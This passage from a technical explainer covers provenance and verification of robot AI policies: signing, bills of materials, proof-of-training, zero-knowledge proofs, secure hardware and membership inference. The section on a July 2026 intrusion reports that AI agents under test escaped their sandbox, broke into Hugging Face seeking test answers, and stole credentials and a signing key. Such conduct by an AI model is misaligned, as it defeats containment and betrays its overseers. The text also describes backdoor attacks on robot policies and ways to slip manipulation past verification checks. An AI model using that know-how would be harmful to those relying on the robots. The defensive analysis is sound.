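If someone later discovers a poisoned community dataset, a compromised base checkpoint or an unsafe version of LeRobot, the owner's software can search this list for it in seconds. An owner with two hundred arms would benefit much more than an owner with one, because the alternative is comparing two hundred model cards by hand.

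Both formats also let a supplier state whether its list is complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness. If the integrator marks its list of training data as complete, it is claiming that the model was trained on nothing else. The integrator's word is still the only evidence, but a customer can more easily hold a supplier responsible for a false statement than for saying nothing.

Software practitioners brought together by Rahman and colleagues said they had to trust their vendors' bills of materials fully, because the only way to verify one was slow manual reverse engineering. Vendors did not always update a list when the product changed, and the lists covered direct components but omitted the components inside them. If a robot supplier's list had the same gap, it would name SmolVLA but leave out its backbone, SmolVLM-2, and so would not show the web data behind that backbone.

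In 2024 the consortium MLCommons released *Croissant*, a common metadata format for datasets. A Croissant file gives a dataset's name, licence and creators, lists where its files are and can include a hash for each. It also describes how the records are structured, such as which column holds the joint positions. An extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data, which contributors could use to answer some of an auditor's questions about who recorded an episode and where. Hugging Face automatically generates Croissant files for many of the public datasets it hosts, but these files, like LeRobot's automatic dataset cards, omit whatever the contributor didn't supply.

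### Who signs models

Some model hubs are adopting signing faster than others. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop OMS, says NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are "actively adopting" the standard. HiddenLayer has an interest in the standard's success, and the phrase could mean anything from running a trial to signing every model. The company's two examples don't include Hugging Face, where most users get OpenVLA, SmolVLA and GR00T.

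A developer doesn't need to wait for the hub, however, because an OMS signature is an ordinary small file that can be uploaded with the weights. It works for every identical copy, wherever the user downloads it. The effort of signing is therefore not a good reason to release an unsigned checkpoint.

It is unclear whether any robot policy ships with a signature or a bill of materials. An integrator can check a particular release by looking for a signature file in the repository and asking the developer which identity should have signed it. If the developer can't answer, the integrator can't tell whether the right party signed the release.

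Bills of materials for AI seem less mature. In early 2025, Spoczynski and colleagues knew of no framework apart from Atlas that used such a format to track a model's components. Software can fill in a bill of materials from a model's public page, but it can't supply details the developer left out. The first version of the OMS format covers files and their signer, but not training-data sources or the hardware used, which Maruseac and colleagues planned to add.

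### Code that arrives with the model

A model repository can contain both a checkpoint and programs. Some models need their own code to run, and loading software may have a setting that lets it download and execute that code. OpenVLA's standard loading instructions turn this setting on, so an integrator who follows them is trusting the developer's code as well as its weights.

A model's weights file may be unsafe to load. For years many developers saved models in *pickle*, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's program on the user's computer. Hugging Face introduced a safer format, *safetensors*, in 2022, according to infosecge's *CVE-2026-25874*. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of their layout, but no instructions to execute. OffSeq's *Poisoning the well* reports that attackers are hiding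 malware in models and datasets on Hugging Face.

Malicious code and a backdoor in the weights are separate problems. The safetensors format prevents a file from running code when opened, but it can still store a VLA that drops boxes when a red mug is in view. A signed pickle file can still run harmful code if the signer was dishonest or had a compromised computer.

LeRobot had a related flaw in the code that lets a robot exchange observations and actions with a policy on another computer. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* explains that LeRobot used pickle for these messages and didn't check who had sent them. An attacker who could reach the connection could run programs on the policy server or on the computer controlling the robot. The public record dates from April 2026, and VulnCheck rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affects versions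 up to 0.5.1, and the advisory lists a fix as planned for 0.6.0.

A warehouse's model files could pass every check and still leave it exposed to this flaw, because the attacker wouldn't need to change the model beforehand. The risk is much lower if the policy runs on the arm's own computer and the integrator never enabled the remote connection. The owner should ask the integrator which setup it installed and which version of LeRobot it uses.

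### What the July 2026 intrusion reached

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to their test. Anyone who had downloaded a robot policy from the platform needed to know whether the agents had changed any public files.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host there). It also said it had verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-made software environments) were clean.

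*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarizes a technical timeline that Hugging Face later published. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents accessed five datasets that seemed related to the cybersecurity tests and some operational records of search queries, but no other customer content. The company reports no effect on other customer-facing models or datasets.

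OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more reason for concern about what could have happened. It reports that the agents found 14 exposed user credentials with write access and later gained administrator-level control of several internal clusters. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public Hugging Face dataset. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hugging Face's account, because OpenAI doesn't identify the dataset, and it may have been one of the agent-controlled datasets mentioned in Hugging Face's timeline.

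The agents probably didn't alter any public robot policy or training dataset. Hugging Face had detailed logs and outside forensic specialists, and the agents had no obvious reason to change a robot policy. But Hugging Face says it verified only its own packages. For public models and datasets, it says it found no evidence of tampering, and outsiders can't repeat the investigation.

A SmolVLA user could have checked a downloaded copy against the developers' signature, without relying on Hugging Face's logs. A hash displayed on the platform would have protected users less, because an intruder with enough control could change both the file and the hash. A hash that the integrator had recorded before 9 July would have avoided this problem.

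The incident also shows why signing keys need protection. The agents stole a signing key from a package server inside OpenAI and used it to forge administrator credentials. That key was not used to sign models, but an attacker who stole a developer's model-signing key could give a tampered checkpoint a valid signature.

### Which backdoors signing would expose

Signing works best when an outsider tampers with a base checkpoint after the developer has signed it. The backdoor that Zhou and colleagues designed can survive an integrator's fine-tuning, but the poisoned file would fail the signature check before fine-tuning began. This protection works only if the integrator rejects unsigned files, because an attacker who can't forge a signature may delete it.

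If the attacker works for the developer or has stolen its key, the tampered checkpoint will pass signature verification. Taking over the developer's Hugging Face account wouldn't be enough if the developer signs with a separate identity. With Sigstore, an attacker who also takes over that identity would leave an entry in the public log. A developer that monitors the log could notice a signature it didn't make and warn its users, though some might already have installed the file.

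A supplier can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning and still sign the file honestly, listing the correct base checkpoint and naming the right script and episodes in the attestation. An expert might find the malicious step if the supplier also kept truthful records of what the script did, but a dishonest supplier would be more likely to omit that step. The signature would still give the owner evidence of who delivered the file, which could matter in a dispute after an accident.

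Signing does not expose a poisoned episode that was already in the dataset when the developer hashed it. In the four-episode example, suppose the contributor edited the third episode before uploading it. Its hash is then 31 and the root is 15. The developer signs this root with the private key, which gives a signature of 60, and the check succeeds because $60^3$ leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 187.

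The records become useful once somebody finds that episode by other means. If developers recorded a root hash for every dataset they trained on, an investigator could identify the checkpoints trained on the dataset containing the episode. Integrators could then search their bills of materials for those checkpoints and tell the owners of the affected arms.

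## Proving that a model came from a stated training run

A bill of materials that links a policy to a dataset is only as reliable as the person who filled it in. Suppose the warehouse's integrator gives an auditor the public SmolVLA checkpoint, the fifty episodes, the training script and the finished policy, and says it made the policy by running the script on that checkpoint and those episodes. Signatures can show that nobody has changed the files since they were signed, but not that the integrator ran that script or used only those fifty episodes.

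An auditor can repeat the fine-tuning and compare the results, but the same script, data and random seed usually give slightly different weights on another machine because processors add numbers in different orders. The auditor can replay short pieces of the run and allow for small differences, or use cryptographic proofs or secure hardware instead of a replay.

### Replaying pieces of the run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for developers who want to prove that they trained a model, or to check training they outsourced to other people's computers. The supplier saves the weights every $k$ steps and records which examples it used at each step, hashes of those examples, and the training settings. It then encrypts this record for the verifier and signs it.

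The verifier measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each pass through the data, where a forgery would be easiest to detect. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the $k$ steps on the recorded examples, and arrives at its own weights $W'_{t+k}$. It accepts the segment if

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

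The tolerance has to be larger than the error in an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for a small image classifier. The error was about 0.1 percent of the distance between independent models after replaying one step, but 95.5 percent after replaying the whole run, so an honest replay ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. The error grows because each step starts from the slightly different weights left by the previous one. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut the error to about 57 percent, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass through the training data, as many developers already do, kept the error well below that of a full replay.

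If the checked segments pass, the verifier has good evidence that the listed examples produced them, but much weaker evidence about the segments it skipped. Researchers later showed that a dishonest supplier could forge the records used in early proof-of-learning schemes, and several groups have since proposed fixes.

### How much a tolerance lets through

A dishonest trainer can make any change that stays within $\delta$. To measure how much this matters, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, simulated a trainer that nudged a model towards chosen wrong answers, as hard as the check would allow. They used their own version of the weight-distance test and varied the number of steps between checkpoints. The table gives the share of manipulations that passed the test and still changed the model's answer:

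| Steps between checkpoints | BERT-large (text) | Qwen3-4B (text) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

These figures probably overstate the danger to a robot. Su and colleagues chose examples on which the model was already close to changing its output, so a tiny change to the weights was enough. A backdoor that makes an arm drop boxes probably needs a larger change, which would be easier to detect. But ordinary testing would not have exposed the manipulations. In one experiment, all ten attacks on the image classifier worked, while its accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent.

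Su and colleagues address this by comparing *gradients*, the corrections that training would make next, instead of weights. After replaying a stretch of training, the verifier uses the same examples to compute the gradient at its own weights and at the supplier's. It sorts the differences by size and compares them, percentile by percentile, with the differences seen in honest replays on ten types of graphics processor. This can reveal a change concentrated in a few weights, which a single overall distance might hide. No manipulation they tried passed this test, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. When they reused an acceptance boundary on different data or settings, they wrongly rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest stretches.

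The check added 14.3 percent to the computation for a run of a million steps, with five verifiers replaying 5 percent of the run. At 2,000 steps per stretch, that is 25 of 500 stretches, so a supplier that trained on poisoned data in only one stretch would have a 95 percent chance of that stretch not being replayed. To deter this, Su and colleagues make the supplier pay a deposit, about $493 in their example, which it loses if it is caught. They assume that suppliers want to maximise their profit, but a saboteur might be willing to lose $493.

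The warehouse's fine-tuning is short enough to avoid this problem. A run of 20,000 steps has only ten such stretches, so an auditor could replay all of them with roughly the same compute as the original fine-tuning.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results, and shares its rounding decisions with the auditor. This method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA processor, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Su and colleagues, who developed a competing method, calculate that it takes 4.75 times as much extra computing as theirs and more than 1,100 times as much storage.

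An integrator that sends its fine-tuning to a cloud company can check the work without asking that company for a proof. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes a method in which the client splits the job into pieces, also gives random pieces to several cloud providers, and compares the results. The method addresses backdoors planted by a training service, but 64 percent of the manipulations got through in Su and colleagues' test with seven servers.

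### Testing for omitted and added data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe *proof-of-training-data*, in which a supplier must show which dataset produced the weights, not just that someone did the work of training. The proof must hold even if the supplier has unlimited computing power to fake it. The supplier gives the verifier a *training transcript* containing the data, the code and settings, and the intermediate checkpoints.

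Their repair for forged records ties the random seed to the dataset:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ joins the values end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number that the supplier picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order, so the supplier can't easily find a harmless-looking dataset to match the checkpoints from a secret run. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so for the warehouse's policy the seed would mainly determine the order.

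To detect omitted data, the verifier uses the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen examples} - \text{loss on } d,$$

where the *loss* is the model's error. The verifier checks how much $M$ rises between two checkpoints for the examples that the supplier says it used there. It takes the rise for unseen examples as a baseline, and by definition 10 percent of those fall in the bottom tenth. If the supplier really trained on the listed examples, far fewer of them will fall that low. Suppose only 2 percent do. Then the supplier left out at most about

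$$\frac{0.02}{0.10} = 20\%$$

of the examples in that segment. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, this test could distinguish honest training from a run that omitted 5 percent of the data, after looking at 1 percent of the examples.

Added data is harder to find, because a verifier cannot test the model on examples it doesn't know about. It looks instead for segments where the weights moved unusually far, then retrains those segments. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the supplier's checkpoints and $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's result, it computes

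$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}.$$

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the result is 0.05. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment, either 50 percent more of the same kind of text or 5 percent computer code. Retraining exposed the addition in both cases.

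The proof-of-training-data tests would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments of the training run, and they cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. A robot backdoor can need very little data; in the Lego experiment, three poisoned episodes among 323 were enough. Proof-of-training-data can therefore give good evidence that a model was trained on the stated data, but in the cases that matter most for security, it gives only weak evidence that no other data was used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes proof-of-learning as a way to check that a developer used no other dataset, but notes that checking every step amounts to reproducing the training.

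The tests for omitted data and data order cost about 1.3 percent of the original training, before any retraining. For OpenVLA's robot training, that would be

$$0.013 \times 21{,}504 \approx 280 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or $560 at the two-dollar rate assumed earlier. The price is attractive, but Choi and colleagues tested only language models, with up to a billion parameters, and mostly looked at training that used each example once. Robot fine-tuning repeats its data far more often. Fifty episodes of 15 seconds at 30 frames a second give 22,500 frames. If each of 20,000 steps uses 64 frames, the policy sees every frame about 57 times. After a few passes it would have seen all of them already, so the rise in $M$ might be too small to measure. Choi and colleagues say the tests may need adjusting for this kind of training.

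Their protocol also excludes reinforcement learning, because the supplier can't fix the dataset in advance. It therefore doesn't cover the last training stage of Qwen-VLA or π\*0.6's learning from the robots' own attempts.

### Proofs that keep the data hidden

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Much of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, and a simple check shows how a verifier can test a product without redoing it. Suppose a supplier claims that

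$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier picks a random column vector, say $(1,2)$. Multiplying it by the second matrix gives $(2,7)$, and multiplying that by the first gives $(16,34)$. The claimed product also turns $(1,2)$ into $(16,34)$, so it passes. If the supplier had written 13 instead of 12, the claimed product would have given $(16,36)$, and the verifier would have rejected it. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than the full multiplication.

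Real systems use related random checks on values hidden behind cryptographic commitments, which fix a value without revealing it. The supplier commits to the data and the weights, trains the model, and produces a proof for each update. The verifier runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof. An accepted proof shows that the declared training rule, applied to the committed data, produced the committed weights. The verifier doesn't rerun the training, so it doesn't need a tolerance for differences between the original run and a replay. If the proofs cover every step from a known checkpoint to the delivered policy, they also show that no other data was used in that part of the training.

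The supplier has to reveal the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the proof or the verification program contains this procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

The main obstacle is how long the proofs take to produce. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier smaller than SmolVLA. At that rate, proving 20,000 steps would take about 208 days.

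Proving the training of only a LoRA adapter takes less computation. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved single fine-tuning steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the largest in these experiments. With one example per step, each proof took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 processor, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. Verification took less than four seconds.

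One of their test models was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA. Its commitments took 232 seconds, and its proof took at least as long as the 122 seconds for the smallest model. For 20,000 steps, that gives a minimum of

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times (122 + 232)}{86{,}400} \approx 82 \text{ days}.$$

The integrator would need much longer with dozens of examples per step, unless the system could prove them together more efficiently.

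*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports better figures, also for adapters. Proofs took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step depending on the adapter's size, so 20,000 steps would take roughly four to seven days. A laptop checked the final proof for a whole run in under a fifth of a second. The two papers used different set-ups, so comparing their figures is a poor way to measure progress. Still, an integrator could plausibly wait a week for a proof of its own fine-tuning. Robot pretraining usually changes far more of the network than training an adapter does, and these results do not make proving it practical.

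Liang and colleagues' system, from October 2026, looks much faster, but it lets a trainer prove only how a finished checkpoint scored on test examples. The trainer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the examples. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, however long the training had been. The system could help an auditor test a private policy whose weights the developer won't share. It doesn't prove what data went into training, and it would miss a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include the trigger.

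### Hardware that signs what it ran

Secure hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signed statement from a chip. The supplier trains the policy inside a trusted execution environment, as in the Atlas research system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version of this environment, in which the main processor signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch and each graphics processor supplies its own signed report. The links between the processors are encrypted. A remote verifier can trace the signatures to the manufacturers' keys.

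The signatures don't automatically cover the training data. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an NVIDIA graphics processor's report identifies its firmware and driver. To show that a policy was trained on a particular set of fifty episodes, the supplier also needs a signed record with hashes of the episodes, the starting checkpoint and the trained policy, like the records Atlas produces. If the training program reads only the listed files, and the verifier has checked its code, the record is good evidence that the run used no other data.

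The overhead can be low, judging by Atlas's results on two text models. Still, training a large model entirely inside the secure hardware most people have is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), because that hardware protects only the CPU. The paper's workaround keeps the model and the random choices in the protected part, sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU, and checks a random sample of the results by recomputing them.

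*PAL*M* (2026) notes that newer graphics processors, such as NVIDIA's H100, allow training inside the protected area. This helps an integrator, whose fine-tuning may fit on one machine. A run on 64 processors, like OpenVLA's, would also need a way to combine signed statements from several machines, which Spoczynski and colleagues left to future work.

The verifier has to trust that the chip's isolation works and that nobody has stolen its keys. Su and colleagues cite research showing that AI programs inside secure hardware can still be exposed to attacks through the chip or its host computer. NVIDIA would also have a conflict of interest if an outsider checked how it trained GR00T on its own processors, because the outsider would depend on NVIDIA's keys to verify the company's claims.

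### Costs for a policy of 450 million to 7 billion parameters

The published tests cover models in roughly the same range of sizes as today's VLAs, though they don't all cover the same amount of training:

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with weight distances | ResNet-50 in the original study | Saved checkpoints, plus retraining of chosen segments | Data, checkpoints, settings, a graphics processor |
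| Replay with gradients | Qwen3-4B, training only part of it | 14.3% extra when checking 5% of the run | The same |
| Proof-of-training-data | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 1.3% extra, before any retraining | The same, plus the training code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | OPT, 13 billion parameters, adapter only | About 5 to 13 minutes per one-example step in zkLoRA, including commitments | The proof and the public commitments |
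| Secure hardware (Atlas) | BERT and a BGE reranker | Under 8% extra | Signed records and trusted public keys |

For the replay methods, the number of weights that change matters more than the total. SmolVLA's developers trained about 100 million weights, and a LoRA adapter for OpenVLA has about 98 million. If each of these weights and its two optimiser values take four bytes apiece, a checkpoint is about 1.2 gigabytes, so ten would fit on a cheap memory stick. Su and colleagues also tested honest replays with about a billion trainable weights, and the differences stayed within their limits.

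None of these experiments used a robot policy, and it seems no published experiment has. The nearest evidence is Su and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained in a similar way to SmolVLA's action component. Their method detected every run in which the trainer had altered 10 percent of the pixels. Applying it to a VLA looks like ordinary engineering work, mainly saving the random seeds and the exact frame order, but it still needs to be tested.

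Robotics researchers often use "verification" to mean something other than proving a model's origin. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, covers programs that filter demonstrations, reward good behaviour, rank possible actions and judge a policy's performance. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) and *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describe hidden marks that let an owner later recognise a policy derived from its own. Such a mark could help establish the lineage of the warehouse's policy if the base model's developer had added one and agreed to run the check, but it wouldn't identify the training data.

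### Who could run the checks

Nearly all of these methods require the integrator to cooperate and to prepare before training starts. If it saved no intermediate checkpoints and didn't record the order of the examples, it can't reconstruct an accurate transcript afterwards. It also can't obtain a hardware signature for a run that has already finished on an ordinary machine.

Replay also requires an auditor who is allowed to see the data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest replaying the run on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, while Su and colleagues leave privacy to future work. The warehouse owner would normally receive a certificate that the run passed, but not the supporting evidence. The owner would then have to trust the auditor, and should at least ask how much of the run the auditor replayed.

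With a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware signature, the owner could run the final check without seeing private data. But a proof about a committed dataset is of little use if the owner doesn't know which dataset it is. If the integrator hands over the fifty episodes, the owner can hash them and compare the result with the value in the proof. For a private dataset, the owner would again need an auditor who had looked at the recordings.

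### Poisoned data and unproven backbones

All these methods would certify a policy trained on poisoned data if the supplier declared the data truthfully. If Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned episodes were in the committed dataset, replaying the training run would reproduce the backdoor, and the verifier would accept the policy.

The training script can also be malicious, as in the BadVLA attack. A verifier who replayed such a script without reading it would get matching weights. The methods are most useful when the integrator must commit to a script that someone has reviewed. The integrator would then have to depart from the script to plant such a backdoor, and the verifier could detect the difference.

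A proof of the fine-tuning also doesn't cover how the base checkpoint was trained. Zhou and colleagues' INFUSE backdoor survives clean fine-tuning, so an integrator could start from an infected checkpoint, train honestly and obtain a valid proof. To cover that earlier training, Jia and colleagues require a *chain of trust*, in which a proof for a fine-tuned model comes with a proof for the model it started from, and so on back to random weights.

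For the warehouse, that chain would need proofs for the fine-tuning, SmolVLA's robot training, the SmolVLM-2 backbone, and the language model and image encoder inside it. Honest mistakes add up along the way. If each honest proof has a 98 percent chance of passing, all five pass with probability

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90,$$

so the auditor would reject about one honest supplier in ten. A more basic problem is that the integrator can supply only the proof for its own fine-tuning. The image encoder's history leads back to WebLI, and only Google could prove what happened there.

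## Testing a model for traces of particular training data

When a developer won't prove what it trained on, the model itself may still contain some evidence. Membership inference can work because neural networks often fit their training examples better than similar examples they weren't trained on. Suppose someone exposes a poisoned dataset, and the warehouse's policy descends from GR00T N1.7, whose model card doesn't name its datasets. An auditor could run the policy on the poisoned episodes and check whether it fits them unusually well. A contributor could do the same with her own recordings if she thought a company had used them without permission.

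### Scoring a candidate episode

Peng and colleagues, whose study appeared in May 2026, run the policy on each *time step* of a recorded episode, meaning one set of images with its instruction and recorded action. Their simplest score is the error between the predicted action $\hat{a}$ and the recorded action $a$, with a minus sign so that a higher score is stronger evidence of membership:

$$s_{\text{error}} = -\lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert_1$$

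The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. If the recorded movement is 3.0 cm forward and 1.0 cm down, and the policy predicts 2.8 and 1.1, the score is −0.3.

With a policy such as OpenVLA, a tester who can see the output probabilities can also measure how likely the policy considered the recorded action, written as tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$:

$$s_{\text{likelihood}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(y_j \mid o, x, y_{<j})$$

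Here $o$ is the observation, $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<j}$ are the tokens before the $j$-th. The tester can also score a whole episode by averaging either score over its time steps.

The smoothness score doesn't use the recorded actions at all. It measures how much the predicted action changes from one time step to the next, on the theory that a policy moves more steadily through scenes it knows:

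$$s_{\text{smooth}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert \hat{a}_t - \hat{a}_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

The error score needs only the policy's actions, as long as the tester has the full episode and can feed in its images. The smoothness score needs only the images and instruction. The likelihood score needs output probabilities, which flow-matching policies such as SmolVLA don't produce. Peng and colleagues substituted the model's training error for π0.5, which also uses flow matching, but computing that error requires access to the model's internals.

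The original instruction matters too. Peng and colleagues also tried a score based on the policy's confidence in its output. On OpenVLA, the score worked fairly well with the original instruction but did no better than guessing when a generic question replaced it. The SmolVLA team rewrote many contributors' instructions, so a contributor who tests the model with her own wording might find no trace of an episode the team used.

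### Results on fine-tuned policies

To test the scores, Peng and colleagues split the demonstrations in each of four LIBERO suites in half, fine-tuned policies on one half, and held back the other. They then scored 10,000 time steps and 100 whole episodes from each half.

They report most results as an *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots the share of members found against the share of non-members wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a smaller error counts as a higher score, and three members have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 while three non-members have errors of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The member has the smaller error in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

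The table shows averages over the four suites:

| Score | OpenVLA | π0-fast | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, one time step | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 (training error) |
| Action error, one time step | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Action error, whole episode | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness, whole episode | 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Smoothness identifies training data almost perfectly on OpenVLA but is close to useless on the other two policies, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it without first testing it on the same type of model. Action error is much more consistent, and an auditor can measure it without access to the model's internals.

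Tests with similar AUCs can differ greatly in usefulness. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue for measuring how many members a test finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as 0.1 percent of them. Most earlier tests did poorly by that measure. On single time steps, the action error has nearly the same AUC on OpenVLA and π0.5, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent it finds 70 percent of the members on OpenVLA and only 33 percent on π0.5. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it finds 58 percent and 6 percent, respectively.

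The whole-episode figures look better, but each suite has only 100 non-members, so a perfect score on one suite is compatible with a false-positive rate of a few percent. A test that wrongly flagged 3 percent of non-members would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 100, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$.

A supplier that expects an audit can also make the test less accurate. When Peng and colleagues randomly switched off parts of OpenVLA while it ran, the AUC for the action error fell to 0.72, while the policy still completed 67 percent of its tasks, down from about 70 percent. Stronger settings and most of the other defences they tried reduced the robot's performance more.

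### Why pretraining data is harder to detect

Fine-tuning on a small dataset is close to the best case for these tests, because the computer goes over the same recordings again and again. On one suite, Peng and colleagues trained OpenVLA for 25,000 steps of 128 examples each on 216 episodes, so each episode supplied on average

$$\frac{25{,}000 \times 128}{216} \approx 14{,}800$$

training examples, most of them repeats. The traces appeared quickly. The AUC for the action error was 0.50 before fine-tuning, 0.80 after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The first figure is also a useful control, because it shows that the two halves were equally easy for a model that had seen neither.

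The warehouse's fine-tuning would also use each frame about 57 times, so if the integrator had reused a rival warehouse's recordings for this arm, the rival's owner would have a good chance of detecting them with the test.

Web data in a backbone is much harder to detect. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its developers fine-tuned it on 158,000 conversations, and such models typically train on each example only one to three times. Scoring examples one at a time reached an AUC of only 0.567, where 0.5 is chance.

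Robot pretraining probably falls somewhere between these cases. Peng and colleagues didn't test it, because of the cost. The traces would also vary between datasets in the same pool, because the mixing weights give some far more repeats than others. Later fine-tuning might weaken the traces. So in the GR00T example, the auditor could run the test, but a negative result would be very weak evidence that NVIDIA hadn't used the poisoned dataset.

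### How often a flagged example is a member

Even with known error rates, the meaning of a positive result depends on how many of the candidates were really in the training data. Take a test with the rates for single time steps on OpenVLA, which finds 70 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members. If a share $p$ of the candidates are members, the chance that a flagged candidate is one of them is

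$$\frac{0.70\,p}{0.70\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a test flags 70 percent of the candidates that were in the training data (members) and 1 percent of those that weren't. If half the candidates are members, 98.6 percent of the flagged candidates will be members. If only one in a thousand is a member, that share falls to about 6.5 percent. Among 100,000 candidates with 100 members, the test would flag 70 members and 999 others.

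An auditor who knows that the integrator had a copy of the suspect recordings and a reason to use them is closer to the first situation. One who tests the model for traces of every public robot dataset, without suspecting any in particular, is closer to the second and should treat each hit as a lead to investigate.

### The missing comparison

Peng and colleagues knew the false-positive rate because they had made the split themselves. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider who tests a commercial model can't know it. The rate that matters is

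$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[\text{the test flags } x\big],$$

where $D$ is the developer's data, $x$ is the candidate, and $f$ is a model trained on everything in $D$ except $x$. Measuring it directly would mean training many such models. The outsider doesn't know what $D$ contains and usually couldn't afford the training anyway.

Auditors tend to look for episodes that the developer can't have used, such as recordings made after the model's release, and check how often the test flags them as training data. But newer recordings may come from different arms, cameras and tasks, and the model may fit them worse for that reason alone. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing candidate episodes recorded just before the developer stopped collecting data and comparison episodes recorded just after. However, this limits the test to a short period, and the developer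 may have copied that particular source a year earlier, before the candidates were recorded.

Even a well-matched comparison set shows only how the model treats episodes other than the one the developer is accused of using. A recording of a slow, straight reach might be easy for any competent policy to predict. If the comparison episodes happen to be harder to predict, the test will flag that recording whether or not the developer trained on it.

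Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag examples outside the training data that closely resemble examples in it. The paper describes how an accused company could use those mistakes in court to discredit the auditor. Demonstrations of one task at one table resemble each other closely, so if the warehouse's operator recorded sixty episodes and the integrator discarded ten before training, a test might flag the discarded ten too.

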